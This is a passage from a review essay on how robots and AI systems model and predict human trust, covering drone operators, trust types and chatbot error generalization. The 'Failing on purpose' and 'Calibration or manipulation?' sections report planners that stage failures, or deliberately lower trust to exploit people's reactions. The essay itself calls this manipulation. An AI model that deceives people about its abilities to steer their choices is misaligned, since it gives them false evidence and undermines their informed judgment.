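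Successes with safe objects can also make a trusting person's view less accurate. If the robot is good with bottles and bad with glasses, seeing it clear three bottles will make her less likely to step in when she should.

### Predicting beliefs from early choices

The table-clearing robot represents a person's view of it as one number. Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, tried to predict more specific beliefs. They recruited 73 people from a military school for up to eight simulated missions, each with a different version of a robot scout. In each mission, the robot checked 15 buildings and recommended whether to wear protective gear inside, but it was wrong about three of the buildings. After each mission, people answered 43 questions, many of them about the robot.

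To predict a new person's answers, the researchers found the earlier participants who had made the most similar choices to follow or ignore the robot. They then checked whether the distribution of this group's answers gave the new person's actual answer a higher probability than the distribution of all participants' answers did. For the statement that the robot was capable of performing its tasks, the similar group's answers predicted better for 65.6% of people after five choices and 77.5% after ten.

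These figures don't mean that the system predicted 65.6% of answers correctly, and they don't show how bad the other predictions were. In one example, the five most similar participants all gave answers from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, so the system assigned zero probability to strong disagreement, even though 17% of all participants had expressed it.

People's choices revealed much less about whether they understood the robot, since someone can follow good advice without knowing the reasons for it. Even after all 15 choices, predictions based on similar participants were better for only 52.3% of people on the statement "I understand how the robot makes its decisions."

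The published figures are also averages over all eight missions, and predictions may be harder at a first meeting. In the first mission, 72 people produced 55 different sequences of choices, and nobody followed every recommendation. In the second, following every recommendation was the most common sequence. People seem to have been exploring in the first mission, so they had fewer close matches among earlier participants.

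Even one choice can help predict a person's later choices, though. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, analysed three earlier experiments with similar robot scouts. Whether people followed the first recommendation predicted their later choices better than a 12-item questionnaire about their general disposition to trust. In the third experiment, people who followed the first recommendation followed the rest nearly 12% more often than those who didn't. The difference was nearly 19% when people were compared by their choice immediately after the robot's first mistake. People with higher questionnaire scores in that experiment tended to comply less, the opposite of what researchers would expect. But the questionnaire asked about people in general, so these results don't count against asking someone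 what she expects of this robot.

People's own choices can also affect what they believe about a robot. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), the same three researchers found that people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after accounting for its behaviour and how often they had followed it. A person may therefore think less of a robot after a bad mission that was her own fault. The table-clearing robot's trust-POMDP would not predict this, because it predicts changes in trust only from the result for each object.

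### Failing on purpose

When the robot is bad at handling glasses, the team does better if the person steps in. *Trust-Aware Decision Making* considers this case by giving the robot a 90% chance of failing with the glass. If the robot can't fail on purpose, it now starts with the glass, because the person trusts it least at the beginning and is most likely to stop it then.

The researchers then let the robot fail deliberately with any object and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The new plan starts with the can, to find out how much she trusts the robot. If she steps in, the robot concludes that her trust is already low and doesn't need to be reduced before it reaches for the glass. If she doesn't, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so that she will probably step in when it reaches for the glass.

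The rewards explain why this works. If she lets the robot try the glass, the team's average score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8. Failing with all three bottles loses 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass herself. If each bottle were worth 1 point, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points. Deliberate failure is therefore a good plan only when the demonstration loses few points and the later accident would lose many.

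In 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for one that tried to maximise trust. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.1 standard deviations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the deliberate failures, because the two robots also took the objects in different orders. The researchers never tested deliberate failure on people.

### Calibration or manipulation?

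The case for deliberate failure is that too much trust is dangerous. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) argues that designers should try to match people's trust to what a robot can do, rather than increase it. The arm in these experiments couldn't speak, and *Trust-Aware Decision Making* argues that a warning might not be enough anyway. For example, Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but they may ignore this after thousands of miles without trouble. Watching a robot drop three bottles gives a person a more vivid reason to be careful.

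The objection is that the robot gives her false evidence. It can move the bottles, but it drops them to influence what she does next. Because the planner uses only one number for trust, it can't lower her confidence about the glass without also lowering her confidence about the bottles. Her view of the glass becomes more accurate at the expense of her view of the bottles, and tomorrow she may clear all the bottles herself. So I think the charge of manipulation is fair, even though the robot is trying to prevent an accident.

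A planner's assumptions about people can also lead it to lower their trust for worse reasons. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) simulated a robot that expected people who distrusted it to do the opposite of what it recommended. The robot learned to reduce people's trust on purpose so that it could exploit this reaction. An extra reward for gaining trust stopped the behaviour without much loss of performance. But the same reward could be harmful in the table-clearing task, where the robot that maximised trust did worse because people needed to be wary of it.

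A more recent controller for repeated encounters, such as two cars competing for a lane, balances influence against trust. A robot can keep its influence over people by being unpredictable, but they then trust it less. In a user study, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) found that people trusted this controller more than ones designed only to influence them, and that it avoided the loss in task performance seen with controllers focused only on trust. That result concerns unpredictable behaviour rather than staged failures, but it suggests that designers should consider how much trust a robot loses by influencing people.

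Staged failures could cause another problem if people notice them. The table-clearing model assumes that people don't expect the robot to deceive them. Two of the chess players in Nargund and colleagues' study suspected their AI partner of playing badly on purpose. Someone who suspected the robot of failing on purpose might stop treating its failures as evidence of what it can't do.

The robot could lower her trust openly instead. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) proposes verbal, visual or audible cues for people who trust a robot too much. Even an arm that can't speak could use the shopping robot's gesture and hover over the glass without picking it up. This would warn her about the glass without misleading her about how well the robot handles bottles.

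## Predicting a new operator's trust in drones from 38 earlier operators

The table-clearing robot used one learned rule to predict how an outcome would change anyone's trust, although its participants varied a lot. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) points out that two people can report the same trust at a given moment and still react differently to what happens next. Guo and Yang (2020) account for such differences in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* by giving each person a separate rule. Their model starts with what earlier operators of the same drones reported, then adjusts to a new operator as she reports her own trust.

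### Four numbers for each operator

The model treats trust as a number between 0 and 1. After each task it describes the person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose shape is set by two positive numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the curve's mean, α/(α + β). A success by the drones raises the prediction by adding w^s to α, and a failure lowers it by adding w^f to β. Each person thus has four parameters: the starting values α₀ and β₀, and the increments w^s and w^f.

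The shopping robot kept a similar tally, but it added one for every outcome and assumed that everyone did the same. In one illustration, Guo and Yang set the gain to 20 and the loss to 50. With an invented starting point of 150 and 50, the predictions are:

| What the operator has seen | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |
| One success | 170 | 50 | 0.77 |
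| One failure | 150 | 100 | 0.60 |
| 90 successes and 10 failures | 1,950 | 550 | 0.78 |
| 70 successes and 30 failures | 1,550 | 1,550 | 0.50 |

A first failure lowers her trust by 0.15, while a first success raises it by only 0.02. After 100 tasks with drones that are right 90% of the time, one more failure lowers it by less than 0.02, because the totals are now so large. Her trust therefore settles. If r is the drones' reliability, it settles at

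r × w^s / [r × w^s + (1 − r) × w^f].

This is 18/23, or about 0.78, for drones that are right 90% of the time, and 14/29, or about 0.48, for drones that are right 70% of the time. If the gain and the loss were equal, her trust would settle at the drones' reliability.

The starting numbers don't appear in this formula. An operator with the same gain and loss who started at 0.25 would reach 0.74 after 100 tasks with the more reliable drones, almost level with the optimist. So if Owen watched his robot work and learned from it as Dana does, he would nearly catch up with her. Lasting distrust of a reliable machine requires a different gain or loss, not just a low starting point.

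Multiplying all four parameters by ten would narrow the curve without changing any predicted value. The size of the parameters therefore represents how closely a person's reports should follow the prediction.

### What the earlier operators supply

Fitting the model requires complete records from earlier operators, with a trust report after every task. For each operator, the fit gives the four parameters that make that person's reports most probable. The distribution of these values across operators is the population prior. In Guo and Yang's data, w^f was generally larger than w^s, and α₀ was generally larger than β₀, so people tended to start with a favourable view of the drones. The prior provides a guess about what a newcomer thinks of the drones and how quickly she will change her mind.

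A newcomer first goes through a training session in which she reports her trust after every task. Later she reports it only occasionally. After each report, the model chooses the parameters θ that maximise

log P(θ) + Σ log Beta(t_i; α_i, β_i).

The first term is higher for parameters that were common among earlier operators, and the second is higher for parameters that fit the new operator's own reports, t_i. Each report adds to the second term but not the first, so her reports gradually outweigh the earlier operators' data.

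Suppose two newcomers both report trust of 0.75, then see the drones fail. One then reports 0.60 and the other 0.73. The model gives the first a larger loss relative to her starting numbers, and predicts that her trust will fall more steeply the next time the drones fail. Between reports, it keeps each person's parameters fixed and adds the gains and losses as the drones succeed or fail.

### The test on 39 people

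Guo and Yang used data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people, with an average age of 24, each worked with four simulated drones. They steered with a joystick and checked the drones' photographs for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. An automatic alert indicated whether it had detected a threat, and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Everyone completed 100 trials and reported their trust after each one. Guo and Yang treated each person in turn as the newcomer and estimated the prior from the other 38.

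With ten training trials and a report every ten trials after that, the average error (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for ARMAV, an older model that calculates trust from its previous value, task performance and failures, and 0.139 for Optimo, which treats trust as a hidden variable. Both differences were statistically significant. But Optimo normally also uses the person's behaviour, such as when they intervene, which the researchers removed so that all three models had the same inputs.

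The comparison doesn't show how much the 38 earlier operators contributed, because the researchers didn't test their model without the population prior. They also didn't compare the model with a baseline that repeats the new operator's last trust report, which might do quite well once trust has settled.

They did vary the number of reports:

| Training trials | Later reports | Average error | Standard deviation across people |
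|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | every 10 trials | 0.076 | 0.079 |
| 10 | every 10 trials | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 20 | every 10 trials | 0.071 | 0.051 |
| 40 | every 10 trials | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| 10 | every 2 trials | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| 10 | every 5 trials | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| 10 | every 25 trials | 0.085 | 0.062 |

Longer training hardly reduced the average error. Even the small improvement may be partly due to the scoring, which covered only the trials after training. With 40 training trials, the scoring left out the early part of the session, when most people's trust varied more. Frequent reports after training helped more, but a report every two trials interrupts the operator 44 times, compared with three times for a report every 25 trials.

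The standard deviation fell by a third when training increased from five trials to ten, although the average error fell by only 0.004. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 37 people have an error of 0.06 and two have an error of 0.40. The average is 0.077 and the standard deviation is 0.075. If five more reports reduce those two errors to 0.30 and leave the others unchanged, the average becomes 0.072 and the standard deviation 0.053, almost exactly the published figures.

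After five trials, the standard deviation of the errors was larger than their average. Because errors can't be negative, a likely explanation is that a few people were predicted very badly, though other combinations of errors would fit too. For most operators, five reports and the prior may have been enough. A designer who looked only at the average would see little reason to ask for ten, but stopping at five would mean worse predictions for the people least like the earlier operators.

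### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

Guo and Yang then sorted the participants into three groups using k-means clustering, which puts people with similar values together. They used two measures, the model's error for each person and the average logarithm of the person's trust. Logarithms fall steeply near zero, so the second measure separates people who report almost no trust from those whose trust is just below average.

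Most participants were *Bayesian decision makers*, whose trust followed the drones' performance and then settled, as the model predicts. The name describes how they revised their trust, which could still settle at the wrong level. For example, the operator with a gain of 20 and a loss of 50 fits the description, although her trust in drones that are right 70% of the time settles at 0.48. *Oscillators* reported trust that swung up and down much more than the model predicted. *Disbelievers* reported constantly low trust. Four of the 39 participants almost always gave very low ratings.

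Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three groups among 130 people who did a similar task with less reliable alerts, which were right between 62% and 70% of the time. Their average parameters show how the groups differed:

| Group | People | α₀ | β₀ | w^s | w^f | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 231.93 | 128.35 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
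| Disbelievers | 25 | 71.78 | 335.22 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 3.83 | 3.47 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |

An operator with the disbelievers' average parameters would start with a trust of about 0.18 and lose fifteen times as much trust from a failure as she gained from a success. With alerts that are right 66% of the time, her trust would settle at 0.11, so experience with the system would make her slightly less trusting. For the Bayesian decision makers, the average gain was a little larger than the average loss. Across all 130 people, the average loss was larger (2.57 against 1.64), but only because of the disbelievers. A robot that used the overall averages as its default would therefore overestimate most operators' sensitivity to failure.

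The oscillators' parameters are tiny, which makes the curve very wide. Its standard deviation at the start is about 0.17, compared with 0.03 for the Bayesian decision makers. The model fits oscillators by allowing their reports to fall almost anywhere, which doesn't help a drone decide what to do next. Their error is also high partly because the researchers used it to form the groups.

### Did the prior help the four disbelievers?

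At a first meeting, the prior would have misled the drones about these four disbelievers. Each disbeliever's prior was built from 38 operators, most of whom started with a favourable view and only three of whom were disbelievers. The experiment didn't measure the size of this initial error, because even the shortest training session provided five reports.

The model probably predicted disbelievers well once they had reported their trust a few times, because someone who repeatedly reports 0.05 is easy to predict, even if the model expected 0.75 at first. In Chung and Yang's study, the error for disbelievers was almost as low as for Bayesian decision makers, though that model received a new report after every trial. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) also reports low errors for disbelievers when the model had 20 initial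 reports and another after every fifth site.

The prior could have helped sooner if it had linked the parameters. Guo and Yang treated all four as independent because they had so little data, much as the rescue robot treated the commander's knowledge of two corridors as unrelated. If people with a very low starting point also tend to have a large loss, a linked prior would let the model predict from a first report near zero that failures will sharply lower this person's trust.

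An agent can also predict that someone distrusts the drones without knowing what to do about it. Chung and Yang's disbelievers followed the alert without checking it in 18% of trials, compared with 42% for Bayesian decision makers. The time they spent checking photographs hurt their steering scores, which were 562 out of 1,000 compared with 695, but they detected threats about as well as everyone else.

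Some of that checking was sensible. In the sessions where the alert was right 62% of the time, it warned of danger 44 times, but only eight of those warnings were correct. When it reported that a site was clear, it was right 54 times out of 56. An operator could reasonably have distrusted the warnings and relied on the all-clear reports, but the model uses a single number for both. This can't explain all the disbelievers, who were about as common at every level of reliability, but it does mean that a drone shouldn't treat every low rating as a mistake to correct.

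### How many types are there?

Bhat and colleagues found the three groups again in a more complicated task. A simulated drone advised 45 people whether to send an armoured robot into each of 100 houses or go in directly, which was faster but risked injury. The model counted the drone's advice as a success if following it would have earned more than ignoring it. The model's average error was 0.127, higher than in the surveillance task. Oscillators reported more frustration than Bayesian decision makers, so their changing ratings may reflect how they felt about the task as well as what they expected of the drone.

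Researchers using other tasks and measures found different groups. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), Liu, Akash and colleagues showed people recordings of a partly automated car that sometimes braked late at junctions. They sorted 138 viewers into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" people. The skeptical group started with less trust and lost it faster when the car braked late. Using a separate model for each group reduced the average squared error in predicted trust by about 30%. Splitting people by age, gender or driving style reduced the error by at most 11% and sometimes increased it.

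These gains show that the groups differed, but a car couldn't have achieved them straight away with a new driver, because Liu and colleagues assigned people to groups using their reactions throughout the drive, including how their trust fell and recovered after late braking. They suggest that a small amount of data would be enough to assign a new driver to a group, but they didn't test this.

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, grouped people by how their trust changed, not by its average level. Fifty-one people supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for survivors. About 59% were "ambivalent", 33% were "pessimistic" and lost trust more quickly than they gained it, and 8% were "optimistic" and did the opposite.

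The researchers fitted their models to one session and tested them on the next. Models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had a lower maximum error than models fitted to each individual. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the individual models fitting quirks of the first session that didn't recur, which is a good reason to borrow data from similar people. But maximum error reflects only the worst prediction for each kind of model, and the worst among a handful of optimists will tend to be better than the worst among everybody. The people in the second session also weren't newcomers, because the researchers had already used each person's first session to choose that person's group.

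*Authorship Drift* (2026) sorted people who wrote with a language model into five patterns by their trust in the model and their confidence in themselves. On average, trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while self-confidence fell by about the same amount. So the number of types depends on the task and on what the researchers measure. A robot can use such groups to predict a new user's trust without assuming that a disbeliever in one system would be a disbeliever in another.

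### Choosing a type for a newcomer

Chung and Yang tried to identify a person's type before the first trial. They gave people a questionnaire covering 28 characteristics, seven of which differed significantly between the types. Disbelievers, for example, tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. A decision tree using these seven characteristics assigned the correct type 70% of the time, and correctly identified 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators.

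The tree's overall accuracy of 70% is no better than labeling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, since 91 of the 130 participants were. The tree may be better at finding the unusual people, but the evidence for that is weak. Chung and Yang describe a test on a fifth of the participants, or 26 people, but no whole number of correct answers out of 26 gives 70.0%. The published rates do fit the whole sample, with 91 of 130 people classified correctly, including 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators. If the rates were calculated that way, they include people used to train the tree, and the tree misclassified 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers. A robot that relied on it would treat about two in five ordinary operators as unusual.

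Low expectations of automation are the most promising clue, since Chung and Yang found them among disbelievers, and so did Bhat and colleagues. Agreeableness differed between the groups in the smaller study but not in the larger one. A general tendency to trust automation differed only marginally in both. Asking a newcomer how well she expects this system to work may therefore be better than giving her a personality test.

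The robot could also wait to see how her trust changes, but a few reports may not reveal her type. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, analysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used an AI assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each answer, people learned whether it was correct and reported how likely the assistant was to be right in future. They left their rating unchanged in 67.3% of trials.

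Such a flat series of reports could come from somebody whose opinion is fixed, or from somebody who rounds to the nearest ten or can't be bothered to move the slider. Biswas and colleagues tested whether ten trials were enough to identify a pattern by simulating people who followed known rules. Their method correctly identified 60% of those who never changed their reports, 40% of those who reacted differently to successes and failures, and as few as 4% of some other types. A newcomer's first ten reports may therefore show her level of trust better than they show how she will revise it.

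Another method does not need types. Before each task, Biswas and colleagues asked people what they would believe after a single correct answer and after a single wrong one. Suppose a newcomer puts the assistant's chance of being right at 0.70, and says she would raise it to 0.73 after a success or lower it to 0.63 after a failure. Both answers fit a pseudo-count of nine. If she said 0.40 after a failure, no single pseudo-count would fit both answers, but Guo and Yang's model could fit them with a larger loss. In that model, her starting estimate and her two hypothetical ones are enough to predict the whole course of her trust.

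People may not predict their own reactions that well. In 440 of the 720 blocks of trials, the answers were consistent enough for the researchers to calculate a pseudo-count. Reported beliefs then moved, on average, only about half as far as predicted by a benchmark based mostly on those answers. Asking a new operator three questions could still give a better first guess than averaging the 38 earlier operators, especially for a disbeliever, whose answers would reveal her low starting point before the first trial.

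*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) also gives each user a separate starting estimate, in a chatbot for hiring, legal and financial questions. The chatbot then updates the estimate based on whether the user accepts its answers, weighted at about 85%, and on the user's ratings, weighted at about 15%. This weighting would make the estimate less dependent on a slider that users don't move. But a disbeliever who accepts an answer only after checking it could look like someone who trusted it from the start.

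### A different population, a changing drone

The evidence for the three groups comes mainly from young adults. The average age was 24 in Guo and Yang's data and about 23 in the two later studies from the same research group. In all three studies, people completed 100 trials in a single session, so the results don't show whether a disbeliever would still be one a month later.

A prior based on these operators could be badly wrong for other groups. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* estimated that its 16 participants, whose median age was 35, had a 94% chance of starting with low trust. The researchers suggest that age and failures during the practice trials may be among the reasons. If the failures were the cause, a robot would need to know what new users had just seen, as well as who they were, before using earlier users' trust to predict theirs.

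The drones' reliability also stayed constant throughout each session, and the model depends on that. Like the shopping robot's tally, the model ignores the order of events, so a planner such as the one in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* only has to store α and β. Suppose the operator with a gain of 20 and a loss of 50 has seen 90 successes and 10 failures when the drones develop a fault and fail ten times in a row. Unless she gives a new report, the model will still estimate her trust at 0.65 after those ten failures. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) found that the order of an agent's performance did affect people's trust, and suggests that recent events may count for more.

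The model also requires immediate feedback on whether each task succeeded. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds an elderly person about a medical appointment, unaware that the doctor has moved it. The person's trust falls only later, at the doctor's office, and the robot counts the reminder as a success until someone tells it what happened.

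## What people conclude about a chatbot from its first answers

Guo and Yang's drones did one job, so a single number could describe how much an operator trusted them. People use the same chatbot to correct an essay, plan a weekend and ask about a rash. A newcomer who has seen it do only one of these has to guess how well it does the others, so an accurate estimate of her view would include those guesses.

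### From one question to another

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the *human generalization function*. They write it as b(x | x′, f), a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, x′. To measure it, they asked people online to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered another question and let them revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models and ranged from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

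In a pilot, most random pairs of questions didn't change people's estimates. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in the next. They collected 18,972 examples and tested their predictions on 492 of them, each judged by at least eight people.

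Given one test pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, the trained BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and a prediction based only on whether the earlier answer was right scored 60%. GPT-4, given just ten examples, scored 64%. People are probably less predictable than the 81% suggests, because the researchers drew the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of their model's earlier predictions, which left out the doubtful cases.

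People seem to generalize more from a chatbot's wrong answers than from its right ones. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer to one would change someone's belief about whether the model could answer the other, compared with 32% for a right answer. For instance, people are more likely to doubt a model's knowledge of chemistry after it gets a basic question about colour wrong, but they infer little about that knowledge from a correct answer.

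### When the better model does worse

A more capable model can be less reliable in use if people generalize badly from its answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three kinds. She works out that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only those ten questions, and it gets them all right. She sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do everything easier, and gives it all thirty. It gets twenty right and ten wrong. If wrong answers do enough harm, she would have done better with the first model.

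To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared the answers of eight language models with people's likely beliefs about them. Nobody in the study actually chose where to use a model. The beliefs were BERT's estimates, and the score for each question was

y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, b is the estimated belief, and α is the weight on wrong answers. A user with weight α should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

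After rescaling so that the best possible score was 1, GPT-4 did best at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At 99% it did worst, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, did best, with 0.392. That gap is narrow support for the paper's conclusion that more capable models can do worse when mistakes matter more. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers. The scores imply that people would have given both models a little over a 60% chance of being right on questions the models then got wrong, so seeing one earlier answer evidently gave people little idea of where either model would fail.

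Newer models have replaced all eight, so the ranking no longer matters much. The survey responses may be less dated because they weren't about a particular model, but people may generalize differently now that they have more experience with chatbots.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

BERT could predict many of these changes without revealing what rule people were following. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose one, which they call *human projection*. People judge how difficult a task is for an AI partly by how difficult it is for humans:

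perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. They also assume that the AI has a single level of ability, as examiners do with students. Success on a hard task is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured difficulty by the share of adults who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person. It got about a fifth of them wrong at every level of difficulty.

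In December 2023, 911 participants tried ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one. Their average estimate was 80%, which was nearly right, but it fell from about 90% for the easiest problems to 65% for the hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones.

Another 222 participants made the same estimates for a randomly chosen person, and these fell twice as steeply with difficulty as the estimates for ChatGPT. This could mean that people only partly believe that the same things are hard for AI. It could also mean that they apply the same rule to AI but start from a higher estimate of its ability. Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of this group who were most optimistic about people, the estimates fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT. Participants may have thought of ChatGPT much as they would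 a very good student.

In another part of the experiment, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance on a very hard problem, saw it succeed or fail on a different one, and estimated again. They raised their estimates more after a success on a hard problem and lowered them more after a failure on an easy one, as the theory predicts. But based on the fitted slope, failing a problem that 9% of people got wrong lowered estimates only about 5 points more than failing one that 77% got wrong.

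That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and current models may not share its flat record. How wrong people's expectations are depends on the model they are using, even if they always form those expectations by the same rule.

### How one silly error can end a trial

An invented example with stronger effects shows how this rule can put someone off a chatbot. A newcomer wants a chatbot to summarise contracts, and will use it if she thinks it has at least a 50% chance of getting a summary right. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an expert, which would get 90% of summaries right, and a 20% chance that it is a bungler, which would get 20% right.

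To try it out, she asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question that Dreyfuss and Raux say ChatGPT has gotten wrong. She assumes an expert would answer it wrong 1% of the time and a bungler 40%. The table compares this with a failure on an obscure tax rule, which she assumes an expert would get wrong 30% of the time and a bungler 90%.

| What she has seen | Chance that it is an expert | Her estimate for contracts | Does she use it? |
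|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 76% | yes |
| It misses the tax rule | 57% | 60% | yes |
| It miscounts the letters | 9% | 26% | no |
| It miscounts the letters, then summarises two contracts well | 67% | 67% | yes |

Suppose the chatbot gets 90% of contracts right, and that counting letters has nothing to do with it. Two good summaries would be enough to bring her back, but she has stopped asking for them. Someone who gives the AI nothing to do, like Owen after he took the box of books from his robot, doesn't see results that could correct their view of it. For the same reason, using no AI at all is always a stable outcome in Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model of adoption.

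A default that contained only her starting estimate of 76% would not predict her departure, because another user might start at 76%, regard letters and contracts as unrelated, and stay at 76% after the same mistake. The chatbot's default therefore also needs to include which tasks a person is likely to connect and how much a result on one will change her expectations of another. For a user it knows nothing about, a reasonable first guess is that she generalizes the way people do when they judge each other.

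With such a rule, a chatbot could pick out the mistakes that need a comment. After miscounting the letters, it could tell her that its spelling errors are a poor guide to its work on contracts, if this is true. It would also have reason to warn her after an impressive success, when she is likely to overestimate it on tasks that look easier. These experiments didn't test such messages.

### Sixty decisions later

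Experience doesn't reliably remove the error. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a random person or an AI. Humans solved 78% of the easier half of the problems and 23% of the harder half, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants earned a little for every correct answer, but saw only the result of the option they had picked. At the end, for more money, they chose who should solve ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

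Fifty-nine participants worked with an AI named Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 worked with a "black box" without any human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

Projection can't fully explain why 45% of the Morgan group still chose badly after 60 decisions. Someone who gave 15 easy problems to each side and compared the scores would find the AI level or ahead about 30% of the time by luck. The difference between the two groups is better evidence because both faced the same problems, and it suggests that a human-like presentation encourages people to apply human rules. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who chose the AI for everything, but people didn't make the best choice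 more often. Many of them seem to have misjudged which problems people find hard.

### Sensible and silly mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Mathematics problems have an obvious order of difficulty, but requests for advice don't, so for advice Dreyfuss and Raux looked at how human a mistake seems. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked. When it goes wrong, it usually gives a good answer to a different question.

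In the summer of 2024, the researchers showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw mistakes a person might make, and half saw odder ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. For example, when a user asked which brand of car seat to buy, the more human mistake was to explain where to install the seat, and the odder one was to discuss brands of baby food.

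The silly mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the sensible ones. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the silly mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the evidence on real use is thin.

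Dreyfuss and Raux regard the stronger reaction as a mistake, because Dewey is accurate overall and its odd errors come from how it matches text. But participants couldn't have known this. If chatbots that confuse car seats with baby food generally do give worse advice, participants were right to be more worried by the silly answers. The experiment used only one chatbot, so it can't show whether such chatbots generally give worse advice.

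### Why newcomers start at different levels

More recent experiments have measured people's initial beliefs about an assistant. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people the same three tasks as in *The Belief Update Gate*, in varying order. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures, so the results don't depend on the abilities of a model that has since been replaced.

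Before seeing any answers on a task, people who generally trusted automation more expected more of the assistant. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust went with a starting estimate 8.4 points higher. If that holds along the whole scale, people at opposite ends would differ by about 34 points. People who knew more about AI also gave higher starting estimates.

Starting estimates also depended on what people believed at the end of the previous task. Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher than another person's began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the assistant was the same each time, and a person who has never seen it plan a trip has some reason to judge it by how well it handled grammar. The problem for a chatbot is that a user's view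 of it on a new task may come from an earlier conversation about something else.

This experiment also recorded real choices about when to rely on the assistant, which Vafa and colleagues had only simulated. At the same level of self-confidence, the odds of handing a question to the assistant were about 1.8 times as high when belief was 30 points higher. People who were more confident in their own answers handed over fewer questions.

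Advertising can change the starting point too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2024 experiment with 470 participants. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and a fourth saw no video. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. For emotional capacities, a category that included having intentions, the average was 2.15 in the companion group and 1.62 in the others. Ratings for bodily capacities stayed close to 1 in every group.

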